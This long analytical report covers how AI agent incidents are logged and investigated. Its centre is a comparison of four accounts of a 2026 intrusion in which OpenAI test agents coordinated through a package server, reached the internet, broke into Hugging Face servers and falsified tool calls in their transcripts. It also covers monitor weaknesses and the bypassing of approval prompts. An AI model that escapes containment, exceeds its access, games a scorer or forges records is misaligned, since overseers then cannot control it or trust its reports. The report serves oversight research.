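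Since the agent writes its own reasons, Vispute and Kadam add a check on the rest of its account. Separate software records the agent's tool calls, its shell commands, and the files it creates, changes or deletes. The agent can read these recordings but can't edit them. After the run, another program compares them with the agent's account, looks for calls that the agent left out or made up, and scores how well the two agree. Vispute and Kadam give the example of an agent that reported searching in the Montreal region when it had actually requested Ashburn.

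For the shop, the provenance record might give the intent at 14:02:58 as "find the credentials for the test database". That would favor the honest mistake over the push to finish, but only slightly, because an agent of either kind could have written it. Comparing the record with intercepted calls would confirm that the search took place, but not the reason for it. Vispute and Kadam admit that an agent may invent a tidy explanation after choosing, or write plausible text with no content. They reply that doctors' case notes and judges' opinions are also self-reported, and people still find them useful. The analogy is fair up to a point, but a hospital can question a doctor years later, while an agent's answers may change when someone rewords the question or condenses its record.

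There is little evidence yet on how well any of this works. Vispute and Kadam have used the system with one agent and plan tests that include an expert review of 50 stated intentions. Until they publish results, the interception of calls is the better-supported part, because it doesn't depend on the agent explaining itself accurately.

### Duties to keep logs in the EU

The EU's AI Act will require some of this by law. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) require high-risk systems to log events throughout their lifetime and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus postponed these articles, along with other rules, to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

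Six months is much longer than some current defaults. OpenClaw deletes its running logs after 24 hours. The software that Vispute and Kadam describe keeps a record for 14 days unless someone marks it for keeping, and by default it also limits the number of records to 50. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. If the shop first learned of the deletion three weeks later, when a customer asked about a missing order, a 14-day record would already be gone.

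Even six months may be too short for some attacks, because someone who slowly plants instructions in an agent's memory might not be discovered until the earliest entries have expired. Pustozerova and colleagues also note that the Act doesn't prescribe fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. A company could presumably comply by keeping a sparse log for the full period, even if an investigator would learn less from it than from a good week-old transcript. The duty wouldn't cover the shop's routine maintenance in any case.

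### What linked records would cost

Long runs produce a great deal of text. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an evaluation of AI research skills that generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, this is close to 10 million words. That much text takes up perhaps 50 megabytes and costs almost nothing to store, but a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to read it.

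Vispute and Kadam estimate that a run of ten steps needs about 560 kilobytes if the system saves the whole state after every step, and 25 to 130 kilobytes in their format. They base this on a stylized example and describe it as preliminary. Most of the saving may come from not storing the same material repeatedly, rather than from recording reasons. If every step adds the same amount, ten complete snapshots contain 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 steps' worth of material, while a log that stores each step once contains ten. That alone would reduce 560 kilobytes to about 100. An investigator can still find exactly what the model received at each step if the log keeps a list of links to the stored items.

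Reading the records takes the most work, and models will have to do much of it. Transect, a tool built by Pilditch and colleagues, divides a long run into phases and has a model label the behavior in each one. It places the labels on a timeline with the recorded events, and a reviewer can trace any label to the part of the transcript it came from. In the 13-million-token evaluation, the labels suggested that the agents had spent their effort on operational work and writing the paper, with little sustained work on hypotheses.

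Pilditch and colleagues warn that using models in this way gives evaluators a lot of freedom. A different judge model or list of behaviors may produce a different account of the same transcript. Transect saves the list and the task context in a reusable file so that others can repeat the analysis. A linked record should include the judge model's name and instructions as part of the evidence for each label.

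Companies can also save money by keeping some logs for less time than others. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer after an incident or when an agent does something riskier, such as making purchases from a user's account. Under this approach, the shop could keep routine runs briefly and any run that involved a refusal or a change of credentials for longer. That rule would have kept this run for longer even if nobody had noticed the loss yet.

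### Privacy and trade secrets

The fullest logs also carry the greatest privacy risk, because a complete transcript may contain a customer's address, a private email or the contents of a medical file. Under EU law, companies should collect no more personal data than they need. Some OpenAI and Anthropic customers have agreements under which the company stores no inputs or outputs unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible in these cases, and suggest that strict conditions for such agreements could at least reduce misuse.

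Two of the recommended fields could expose sensitive data. Pustozerova and colleagues list authentication tokens among the things to record, but someone could then steal the shop's production token from the log. Recording the token's name, or a fingerprint computed from it, would be enough to show that the agent had changed credentials. Recording the state of a tool before and after use raises a similar problem, because for the shop's database that could mean storing a second copy of every customer's orders. A row count and the location of a protected backup would usually be enough.

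Published reports can contain much less than the stored record. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend replacing narrative text with fixed categories, each broad enough to cover several incidents, so that nobody can identify a company from an unusual combination of categories. But broad categories also hide the details that explain an accident. "Deleted data after an access error" protects the shop's identity but omits that the token was in a project file. An investigator or regulator could receive the full account in confidence, while the public receives the categories.

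Companies also worry about their own secrets. A scaffold's instructions may have taken months to develop, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause an incident just to force a rival to disclose them. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators examine a system on the company's premises. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers did this at OpenAI over a total of six days. OpenAI could redact the published account, and the investigators promised to note any redaction that mattered to their conclusions. Such access protects secrets fairly well, but it depends on the company's consent and is probably too expensive for an incident the size of the shop's.

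Fear of punishment may discourage companies from reporting more than fear of losing secrets does. Pustozerova and colleagues point to the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details, and protect the people who report from punishment. Under such a system, the engineer would have more reason to mention the approval prompts. The protection would need limits, though, because the shop's customers may still have a claim against the company.

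### Entries the agent can write or change

All these records lose their value if the agent can alter them, and agents have already falsified entries in records of their own work. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes for METR that current systems still seem relatively bad at concealment, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in visible reasoning and logs. In an OpenAI case Rein links to, monitoring software flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

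But investigators can't assume that this will last. Rein concludes that people should treat an AI system's transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted input if the system might act as an adversary, and should secure the systems that record and display them as critical infrastructure. Display matters because a reviewer rarely sees the raw log. Even a complete record is little help if text the agent wrote can distort how a program displays it or how a model summarizes it.

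A linked record can reduce this risk by recording who or what wrote each entry. The agent's stated intent, the scaffold's copy of the call and the database's own log of the deletion have different weaknesses as evidence. If they agree, an investigator can have some confidence in the record of the call. If the agent's account is the only source, as it always is for the agent's reasons, the report should attribute it to the agent. Pustozerova and colleagues note that an attacker who knows what a reporting system collects could design an attack that it would miss, so even independent records that agree may be incomplete.

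People can alter records too. The engineer who switched off the prompts may be able to edit the shop's log, and a company that fears a lawsuit has reason to delete an entry. The shop could handle both problems by sending each entry, as it is written, to storage where the agent and the engineer can add entries but can't change or delete them. This would preserve what each party recorded before anyone knew there would be an investigation, though an entry could still be false.

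## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion described at four levels

In July 2026, agents in a test at OpenAI tried to falsify the records of their own work, and some succeeded. Many of these agents were also breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Four published accounts of the intrusion each use a different unit of analysis. Hugging Face describes the intruder's actions, METR and Redwood Research describe the agents' goals and cooperation, OpenAI describes its models in their test environment, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the company's decisions.

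### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be persistent. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use one particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package server they all shared.

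Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. On July 8, according to METR, agents stuck on these tasks began leaving one another messages on the package server. Agents also found a way through the server to the internet. On July 10, one of them found Hugging Face access tokens exposed online. Early the next morning, the agents uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server return private files, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's machines.

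By OpenAI's count, they ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets. In under 13 hours they went from access to one machine to administrator access across several groups of servers, and later downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion three days later without knowing who was behind it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Willison explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its connection to the intrusion on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

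### The four accounts side by side

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was a short notice. On July 27, the company published a detailed timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters.

During their six days at OpenAI, the three researchers from METR and Redwood Research had access to about 1,300 transcripts with visible reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day as theirs. In November, Nguyen and colleagues listed the company's decisions over 64 days, working from the other three accounts and a talk that OpenAI staff gave in August at Black Hat, a security conference.

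| | Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period described | July 9–13 | Mainly July 7–13 | April 20 to July 29 | May 26 to July 29 |
| Evidence | Its own server logs, and logs from a machine the agents attacked from | Transcripts with visible reasoning, and the message board | Its own systems, staff and training records | Published accounts |
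| Actors | One autonomous agent | About 700 agents, among 1,200 in contact | Two models, run as a "collective" of agents | OpenAI's decision-makers |
| Purpose | To steal the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | To find the test's solutions | None attributed to the agents |
| Cause | Two weaknesses in how it processed datasets | Impossible tasks, contact between agents and a false belief about the scorer | Impossible tasks, persistence, messages from other agents and weak isolation | Staff let the work go on after warnings |
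| Remedy | Close the weaknesses, replace credentials, speed up alerts | None, by agreement | Stricter isolation, monitoring of visible reasoning, more alignment training, a new response process | Hold the company accountable for its safeguards |

Even the start of the event depends on the unit. Hugging Face's list of actions starts on July 9, with the first action the company could recover. OpenAI's list of key events starts in April, when an agent first wrote a file to the package server, because OpenAI wanted to know how its models had learned to use the server this way.

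### One intruder or 700 agents

The timeline, as quoted in Tildes' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". METR counted each run as an agent and found about 700 attacking agents. About 95% of them used the research model and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts can all be right, because 700 runs of two models from one company could look like one intruder from outside.

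Hugging Face probably saw one intruder because it recovered its record of the agents' commands from one cloud machine, where hundreds of runs would have looked much like one busy attacker. The agents had taken over this machine, which was rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base. Hugging Face's July 16 notice mentioned a "swarm" of short-lived sandboxes, so its investigators knew that the activity was spread out, but they had no way to know that separate runs were writing to one another. According to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026*, neither company's technical documents mentioned the channel between runs before OpenAI's staff described it on August 5.

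The number of agents hardly affected Hugging Face's repairs, because closing a weakness works the same against one agent or 700. It matters much more for explaining how the attack developed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* shows that recovered actions peaked at 7,677 on July 11 and fell to 3,892 on July 12. METR's transcripts show that many agents, including all the main coordinators it identified, stopped at around 01:30 on July 12, and METR thinks some outside process ended their runs. The daily counts alone would also fit an attacker that had lost interest or found what it wanted.

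The transcripts also show a division of labor. One agent found the access tokens and later discovered how to make the server return its files. Another reproduced the method and posted it for everyone. Yet another was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's machines and then assigned work to others. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

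Some agents gave up their own chance of passing. To learn how the scorer worked, agents recruited volunteers to run experiments that would probably end the volunteer's run or ruin its task. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is hard to explain if each agent's only goal was to pass its own test. It makes more sense if the goal belonged partly to the group, or if the model had learned in training to help other agents. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, and found that agents had sometimes used improvised channels during training.

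The runs also weren't independent of one another. The agents read the same board, and many joined only after others had shown that the attack worked. The figure of 700 is therefore better evidence of how quickly the behavior spread than of how often an agent would attack on its own.

### Solutions or the scorer

Hugging Face inferred that the agents' goal was to steal the test's solutions. The inference was reasonable because the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. OpenAI also writes that the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online.

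After reading the agents' reasoning, METR concluded instead that they had searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about a scorer they expected to check their transcripts. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but the paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI didn't run such a check, and METR thinks the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

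METR had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
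| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and solutions or other agents' attempts were the main reason for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully and considers the two reasons hard to separate. Most agents had both, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. METR's emphasis still seems better supported, because an agent that can calculate the flag has little use for a stolen one, and many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

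A list of actions can't distinguish these purposes, since an agent would download the same private dataset for either. OpenAI also had the transcripts, but it may have chosen the simpler description because it classifies the whole episode as reward hacking, its term for earning a reward in an unintended way, which covers both purposes. Still, the difference affects which countermeasures would work. Removing the solutions from Hugging Face would have done little to stop agents that were looking for the scorer. Telling them how OpenAI scored the test might have removed that motive, but they could then have submitted the calculated flags.

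METR also found from the transcripts that agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This contradicts a heading in an early report by Fortune (2026), published in July, which said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The same report quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which fits the evidence fairly well. In one case an agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and another vetoed this as social engineering, although both were using a hacked machine at the time. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

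### Causes in training and in the test

At OpenAI's request, one of the seven questions METR agreed to answer was whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed to the behavior. METR concluded that it did, because an impossible task pushes an agent to look for ways to cheat, and hacking tasks naturally lead it to a package server. OpenAI's figures support this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

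The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved through the intended flaw, but OpenAI puts the share of unsolved tasks at only 22%. The estimate may be too high, or some models may have passed those tasks by other means, which OpenAI could easily have missed if it checked only whether the flag was right. If models did pass by other means, the test was already overstating their skill before the Hugging Face intrusion.

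Only OpenAI could look for causes in training. It reviewed past training runs and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings when the expected tools were missing. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, got into the place where the original was stored and copied it. It received a reward, which reinforced the behavior. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they could work. METR's scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, and METR didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report, so OpenAI is the only source for this part of the explanation.

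After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the scaffold and standing instructions that OpenAI's customers get. This finding is about the model and scaffold together, and it suggests the model's tendency was far from fixed, although OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it used or whether the effect lasts through several days of work. The finding also gives Nguyen and colleagues a good argument, because it means a large part of the danger came from settings that people at OpenAI had chosen.

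### What the company's staff knew

OpenAI's report includes most of the decisions that Nguyen and colleagues criticize. On May 26, an internal team saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after heavy traffic had taken down the package server, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

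Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI knew on July 20 that its models were involved but did not shut down the research models until July 23. It stopped their training on July 25 and found one more version still running on July 29. They count 64 days from the first warning to July 29.

Their list gets an important date wrong. METR dates the exchange of more than 70,000 messages and files among about 1,200 agents to July 8–13, starting 11 days after staff advised against stopping the evaluation. The list puts both events under June 27, with the exchange first, so a reader would think the exchange was already going on when staff gave this advice. The message board in use in June was a different one, on the old server, and OpenAI told METR that the switch to a new server on July 6 had erased that board's messages.

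The criticism still holds after the correction, but it is weaker. OpenAI says responders knew on June 27 that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route into the network, but that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realize on July 5 and 6 that the board existed. An investigator should ask how that information got lost, which matters more than the number of messages. It would also help to know how busy the June board was, and OpenAI may still be able to find out because it preserved the old server's storage.

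Nguyen and colleagues also write that, according to OpenAI's report, the company's rules were "deliberately loosened" for certain workloads. OpenAI says more mildly that the rules varied because some work needed web pages or software packages. Whether this amounts to loosening depends on the normal rule, which OpenAI doesn't specify.

None of the four accounts covers what anyone at OpenAI intended, which could matter in court. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the internet in 1988. Most offenses under the Act require intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would need evidence of people's state of mind, and the agents' reasoning can't substitute for that evidence.

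### Separating level from access, date and scope

The accounts differ in more than their unit of analysis, so their disagreements should not all be attributed to it. A few comparisons help isolate its effect because most other conditions stay the same.

Hugging Face described the intrusion into its servers twice, first in a notice and 11 days later in a timeline. When it wrote the notice, it didn't know which model the attacker had used, and it gave no motive. In the timeline, it named OpenAI's models and inferred an attempt to cheat on a test. Both accounts describe the intrusion at nearly the same level, so the new information must explain the difference between them. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, similarly argues that the public account changed because the evidence did.

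METR's researchers understood the agents' behavior better as they gained access to more transcripts. They visited OpenAI three times with the same questions. On the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They were still unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was, hadn't yet learned that some agents had falsified tool calls, and mistook "PHASEONE", a word in many messages, for a stage of a project. On the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts and could trace nearly any message to the agent that wrote it. They learned that PHASEONE was the name of an agent that had been handing out much of the work.

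OpenAI and Nguyen and colleagues come closest to describing the same evidence at different levels. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Nguyen and colleagues say that it was foreseeable because staff had received several warnings. They take nearly all their facts about the company from OpenAI's disclosures, so the disagreement must come from the choice of unit and from what each side wants to argue. OpenAI has an interest in an explanation based on its models' unusual behavior, while Nguyen and colleagues want regulators to act. OpenAI does concede that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and it is still reviewing its processes. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

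Much is missing from METR's report because the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the damage, and OpenAI's investigation and remedies. The agreement also left out several of the questions METR had recommended in July. METR's silence about the staff's decisions is no evidence that those decisions were sound. The same researchers could have asked about the decisions if OpenAI had agreed, so the omission isn't a weakness of studying goals either.

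The accounts therefore disagree about the number of agents mostly because they were based on different information and written at different times. Hugging Face's view of the agents' purpose differs mostly for the same reasons. The accounts disagree about causes and remedies mostly because they describe the intrusion at different levels and cover different parts of it. Hugging Face could fix only its own servers, so it described weaknesses there.

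### How far to trust METR's evidence

METR is the best source on what the agents were trying to do, but at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified tool calls. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed the word "REAL", but the transcript records a different word. The agents wanted to be able to fool the scorer they imagined. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, and it found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier entries. METR can't rule out better forgeries, and its search missed some cases the researchers knew about.

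OpenAI's report seems to conflict with this finding, because OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received, but OpenAI doesn't say which logs it means. METR guesses that a scoring model, if OpenAI had used one, would have read transcripts like these.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent saw the real time, such as when it ran a command to check the date. The estimates seem accurate where they can be compared with OpenAI's records. METR puts the first leak of Hugging Face's files at around 04:40 on July 11 and OpenAI puts it at 04:38. Their times for the first command on Hugging Face's servers are also within a few minutes of each other. The two accounts agree less well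 on content. In describing the discovery of the access tokens on July 10, METR mentions two that worked and OpenAI lists 14.

METR estimates that it had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The rest was lost mainly when sandboxes reset or transcripts ended early. METR also picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. For 93, it found the exact action that posted the message, and for six more it found a likely author.

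Reading the transcripts was a bigger problem than the gaps. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers gave most of the work to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could check in the time available. The agents also made mistakes that went unnoticed for a while, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts.

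The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The AI reader didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a second AI reader review the case, it replied that the first may have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR thinks its report may therefore give too charitable a picture of the agents' reasoning.

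The AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR saw no sign that they lied but doubts it would have noticed if they had. Hugging Face also used AI to read its logs, but it used GLM-5.2, an openly published model from another developer, after commercial models had refused to process the attack commands. Having a different model reread a sample of METR's transcripts would be a fairly easy check.

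METR couldn't run replays like those Anthropic ran with Mythos 5, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident. METR's findings about motives therefore depend almost entirely on what the agents wrote at the time. OpenAI also limited how much of that reasoning METR could quote directly.

An investigator could check the falsified transcript entries against Hugging Face's logs wherever a command reached Hugging Face, because changing a transcript doesn't change what another company's server recorded. The same comparison might show which of the 700 agents took each of the 17,600 actions.

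## What the choice of unit does to oversight

All the published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion were written after it was over. But people who oversee agents also approve actions in advance, watch agents as they run, search old runs for trouble nobody noticed, and compare systems before choosing one. A unit of analysis that suits one of these tasks can be nearly useless for another, often because of simple arithmetic.

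### Approving before the act

Suppose the shop's agents eventually do 50 maintenance runs a day with 200 tool calls each, and a person has to approve every call. At ten seconds a call, review would take 50 × 200 × 10 = 100,000 seconds a day, or about 28 hours. The shop would need four full-time reviewers. Ten seconds is also too short to find out which database a command will reach, which is what mattered at 14:03:20.

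Like the engineer who switched off the shop's prompts, many developers who start out approving every call later stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied users of Claude Code, which by default asks before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they did so over 40% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

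People who approve one call after another miss many dangerous ones. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which might only mean that most commands are harmless. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, change the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts, which the shop's reviewer would reach a quarter of the way through one run. Developers may be more careful than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss more than half.

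Software handles such small units better because it doesn't get tired. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check of each call, blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted. Anthropic was promoting the feature, and a fair comparison would also need its rate of blocking harmless commands. The check works partly because it uses information from outside the call. After Apollo Research attacked it with invented misbehavior, Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Auto mode also counts blocks across the whole session, and after three in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

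A person could instead approve only the irreversible calls, or approve each run's plan. The table compares the daily approval work at the shop. It uses Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls by its outside customers' agents are irreversible. The times per item are guesses.

| What a person approves | Items a day | Time per item | Total a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 10,000 | 10 seconds | About 28 hours |
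| Every plan | 50 | 5 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Irreversible calls only | 80 | 1 minute | 1 hour 20 minutes |

Requiring approval only for irreversible calls takes little of a reviewer's time, but someone has to decide beforehand which commands count as irreversible. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, searched 355,942 calls from real coding sessions for commands such as forced pushes and recursive deletes, and 0.3% matched. A list limited to those commands would have let the shop's deletion run without review. If the shop added database deletions to the list, its reviewer would see two similar requests within a minute, and only the second would be dangerous.

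People seem to read plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single actions, though many of those rejections are probably about software design, not danger. But the agent may not follow its plan. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a stated plan, the agent abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. The typical plan had six steps and the typical session had 59 actions, so even an agent that kept to its plan would take many actions that no one had approved in detail.

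Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this with three models on four benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, agents completed their declared steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model (the abstract says 22% to 45%). For plans of more than ten steps, the figure never exceeded about 11%. The test was lenient. It allowed any number of extra actions between the planned steps, so the shop's agent could have searched for a token and still counted as following its plan.

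A departure from the plan is not in itself a sign of trouble. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, developers were no more likely to correct the agent's code after sessions in which it had departed further from the plan. Requiring new approval for every departure would therefore mostly interrupt harmless changes.

A scaffold can force an agent to follow the structure of its plan. Oota and colleagues found that this raised success on simulated household tasks from 48% to 92%, although the method that did best also tried several plans and kept the best result. Enforcing the structure wouldn't have saved the shop's orders, because the deletion came at the right point in the plan but reached the wrong database. The shop would do better to approve a plan together with its limits, for example that the agent may delete rows only in shop-test and only with its own account. The scaffold could then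 check both limits on every call without asking anyone.

### Watching during a run

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually than newer users do, but they interrupt the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. It advises governments not to require approval of every action, which would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

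The results with the paid testers support that advice. The interruptions are weaker evidence that anyone is watching for danger, because users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%), and in 17% of cases because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more input. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found interruptions in 4.5% of turns among a different group, open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed came from this dataset.

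Close watching is also least practical on long or complex tasks, where it would matter most. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among Anthropic's outside customers, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model used to classify the calls sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't.

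A person who does watch an agent needs a few good signals more than a scrolling log. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe one such signal from a computational biology laboratory where they did fieldwork. An agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. As a quick check, the lead researcher looked at a plot of the left and right leg tips. A fly's legs alternate as it walks, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This plot checks many steps at once, but it can miss some errors, such as an indexing mistake that shifts every label by one video frame.

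At the shop, a useful display would show the account and database behind each command, but it would have changed to shop-live only as the deletion ran, too late to stop it. Watching works for harm that builds up over many steps, such as Mythos 5's hours-long attempt to get a PyPI account. It can't prevent harm done in a single call unless the scaffold shows the target and pauses before running the call.

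Automated monitors can work with any of the units. Single events are enough to enforce a simple prohibition, but a monitor needs the history of the run to detect that an agent changed credentials after a refusal. Other monitors read the visible reasoning, which comes closest to watching the agent's goals. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three intrusions it had studied in depth, auto mode would have blocked two. A set of offline monitors that read the reasoning but didn't block anything missed the PyPI upload because they accepted Mythos 5's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

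Reading the reasoning would have helped in OpenAI's case. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, notes that OpenAI tested its current reasoning monitor on the old records and found that it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The monitor wasn't running during those evaluations. But visible reasoning is generally becoming less dependable for monitoring. Monitors can also have other weaknesses that only a determined tester finds. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for misalignment and found several new vulnerabilities.

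A monitor that treats every run separately will also miss coordination between runs, as happened before the Hugging Face intrusion. Singh points out that a reviewer may fully understand one task and still not see how a discovery in it changed what agents did in another. Adding reviewers won't help unless someone combines their findings.

### Searching afterwards

OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion on July 21, 2026. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three intrusions by Claude models that the company had found by reviewing its own transcripts. To disclose incidents quickly, Anthropic had used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

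The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic's staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and one recorded a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. A more careful reading of the 141,000 transcripts wouldn't have found it, because that run's transcript wasn't among them.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, subagent logs and many evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking. It first filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would have needed more than 75 working years.

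Anthropic used a different unit at each stage. It searched every transcript for small events, then had Claude read the whole transcript wherever it found one. This is probably the only practical way to search so much material, but the choice of event limits what the search can find. If an agent did serious harm without leaving a web or IP address in the transcript, that transcript was among the 98% that Claude never read. The shop's deletion might have been missed this way. To find similar cases, the shop would have to search for a refusal followed by a change of account, which is possible only if its log records the account behind each call.

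A search can also fail at the reading stage. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, decide whether a session's log supported the claims in the agent's final report. In a sample of 99 claims that were also checked by hand, the model accepted 67% and the human checker accepted 36%. METR had similar trouble with AI readers that favored the agents. Anthropic presumably used a better model for its scan, so these figures don't show how much that scan missed, but they are a reason to check a sample of the transcripts it cleared.

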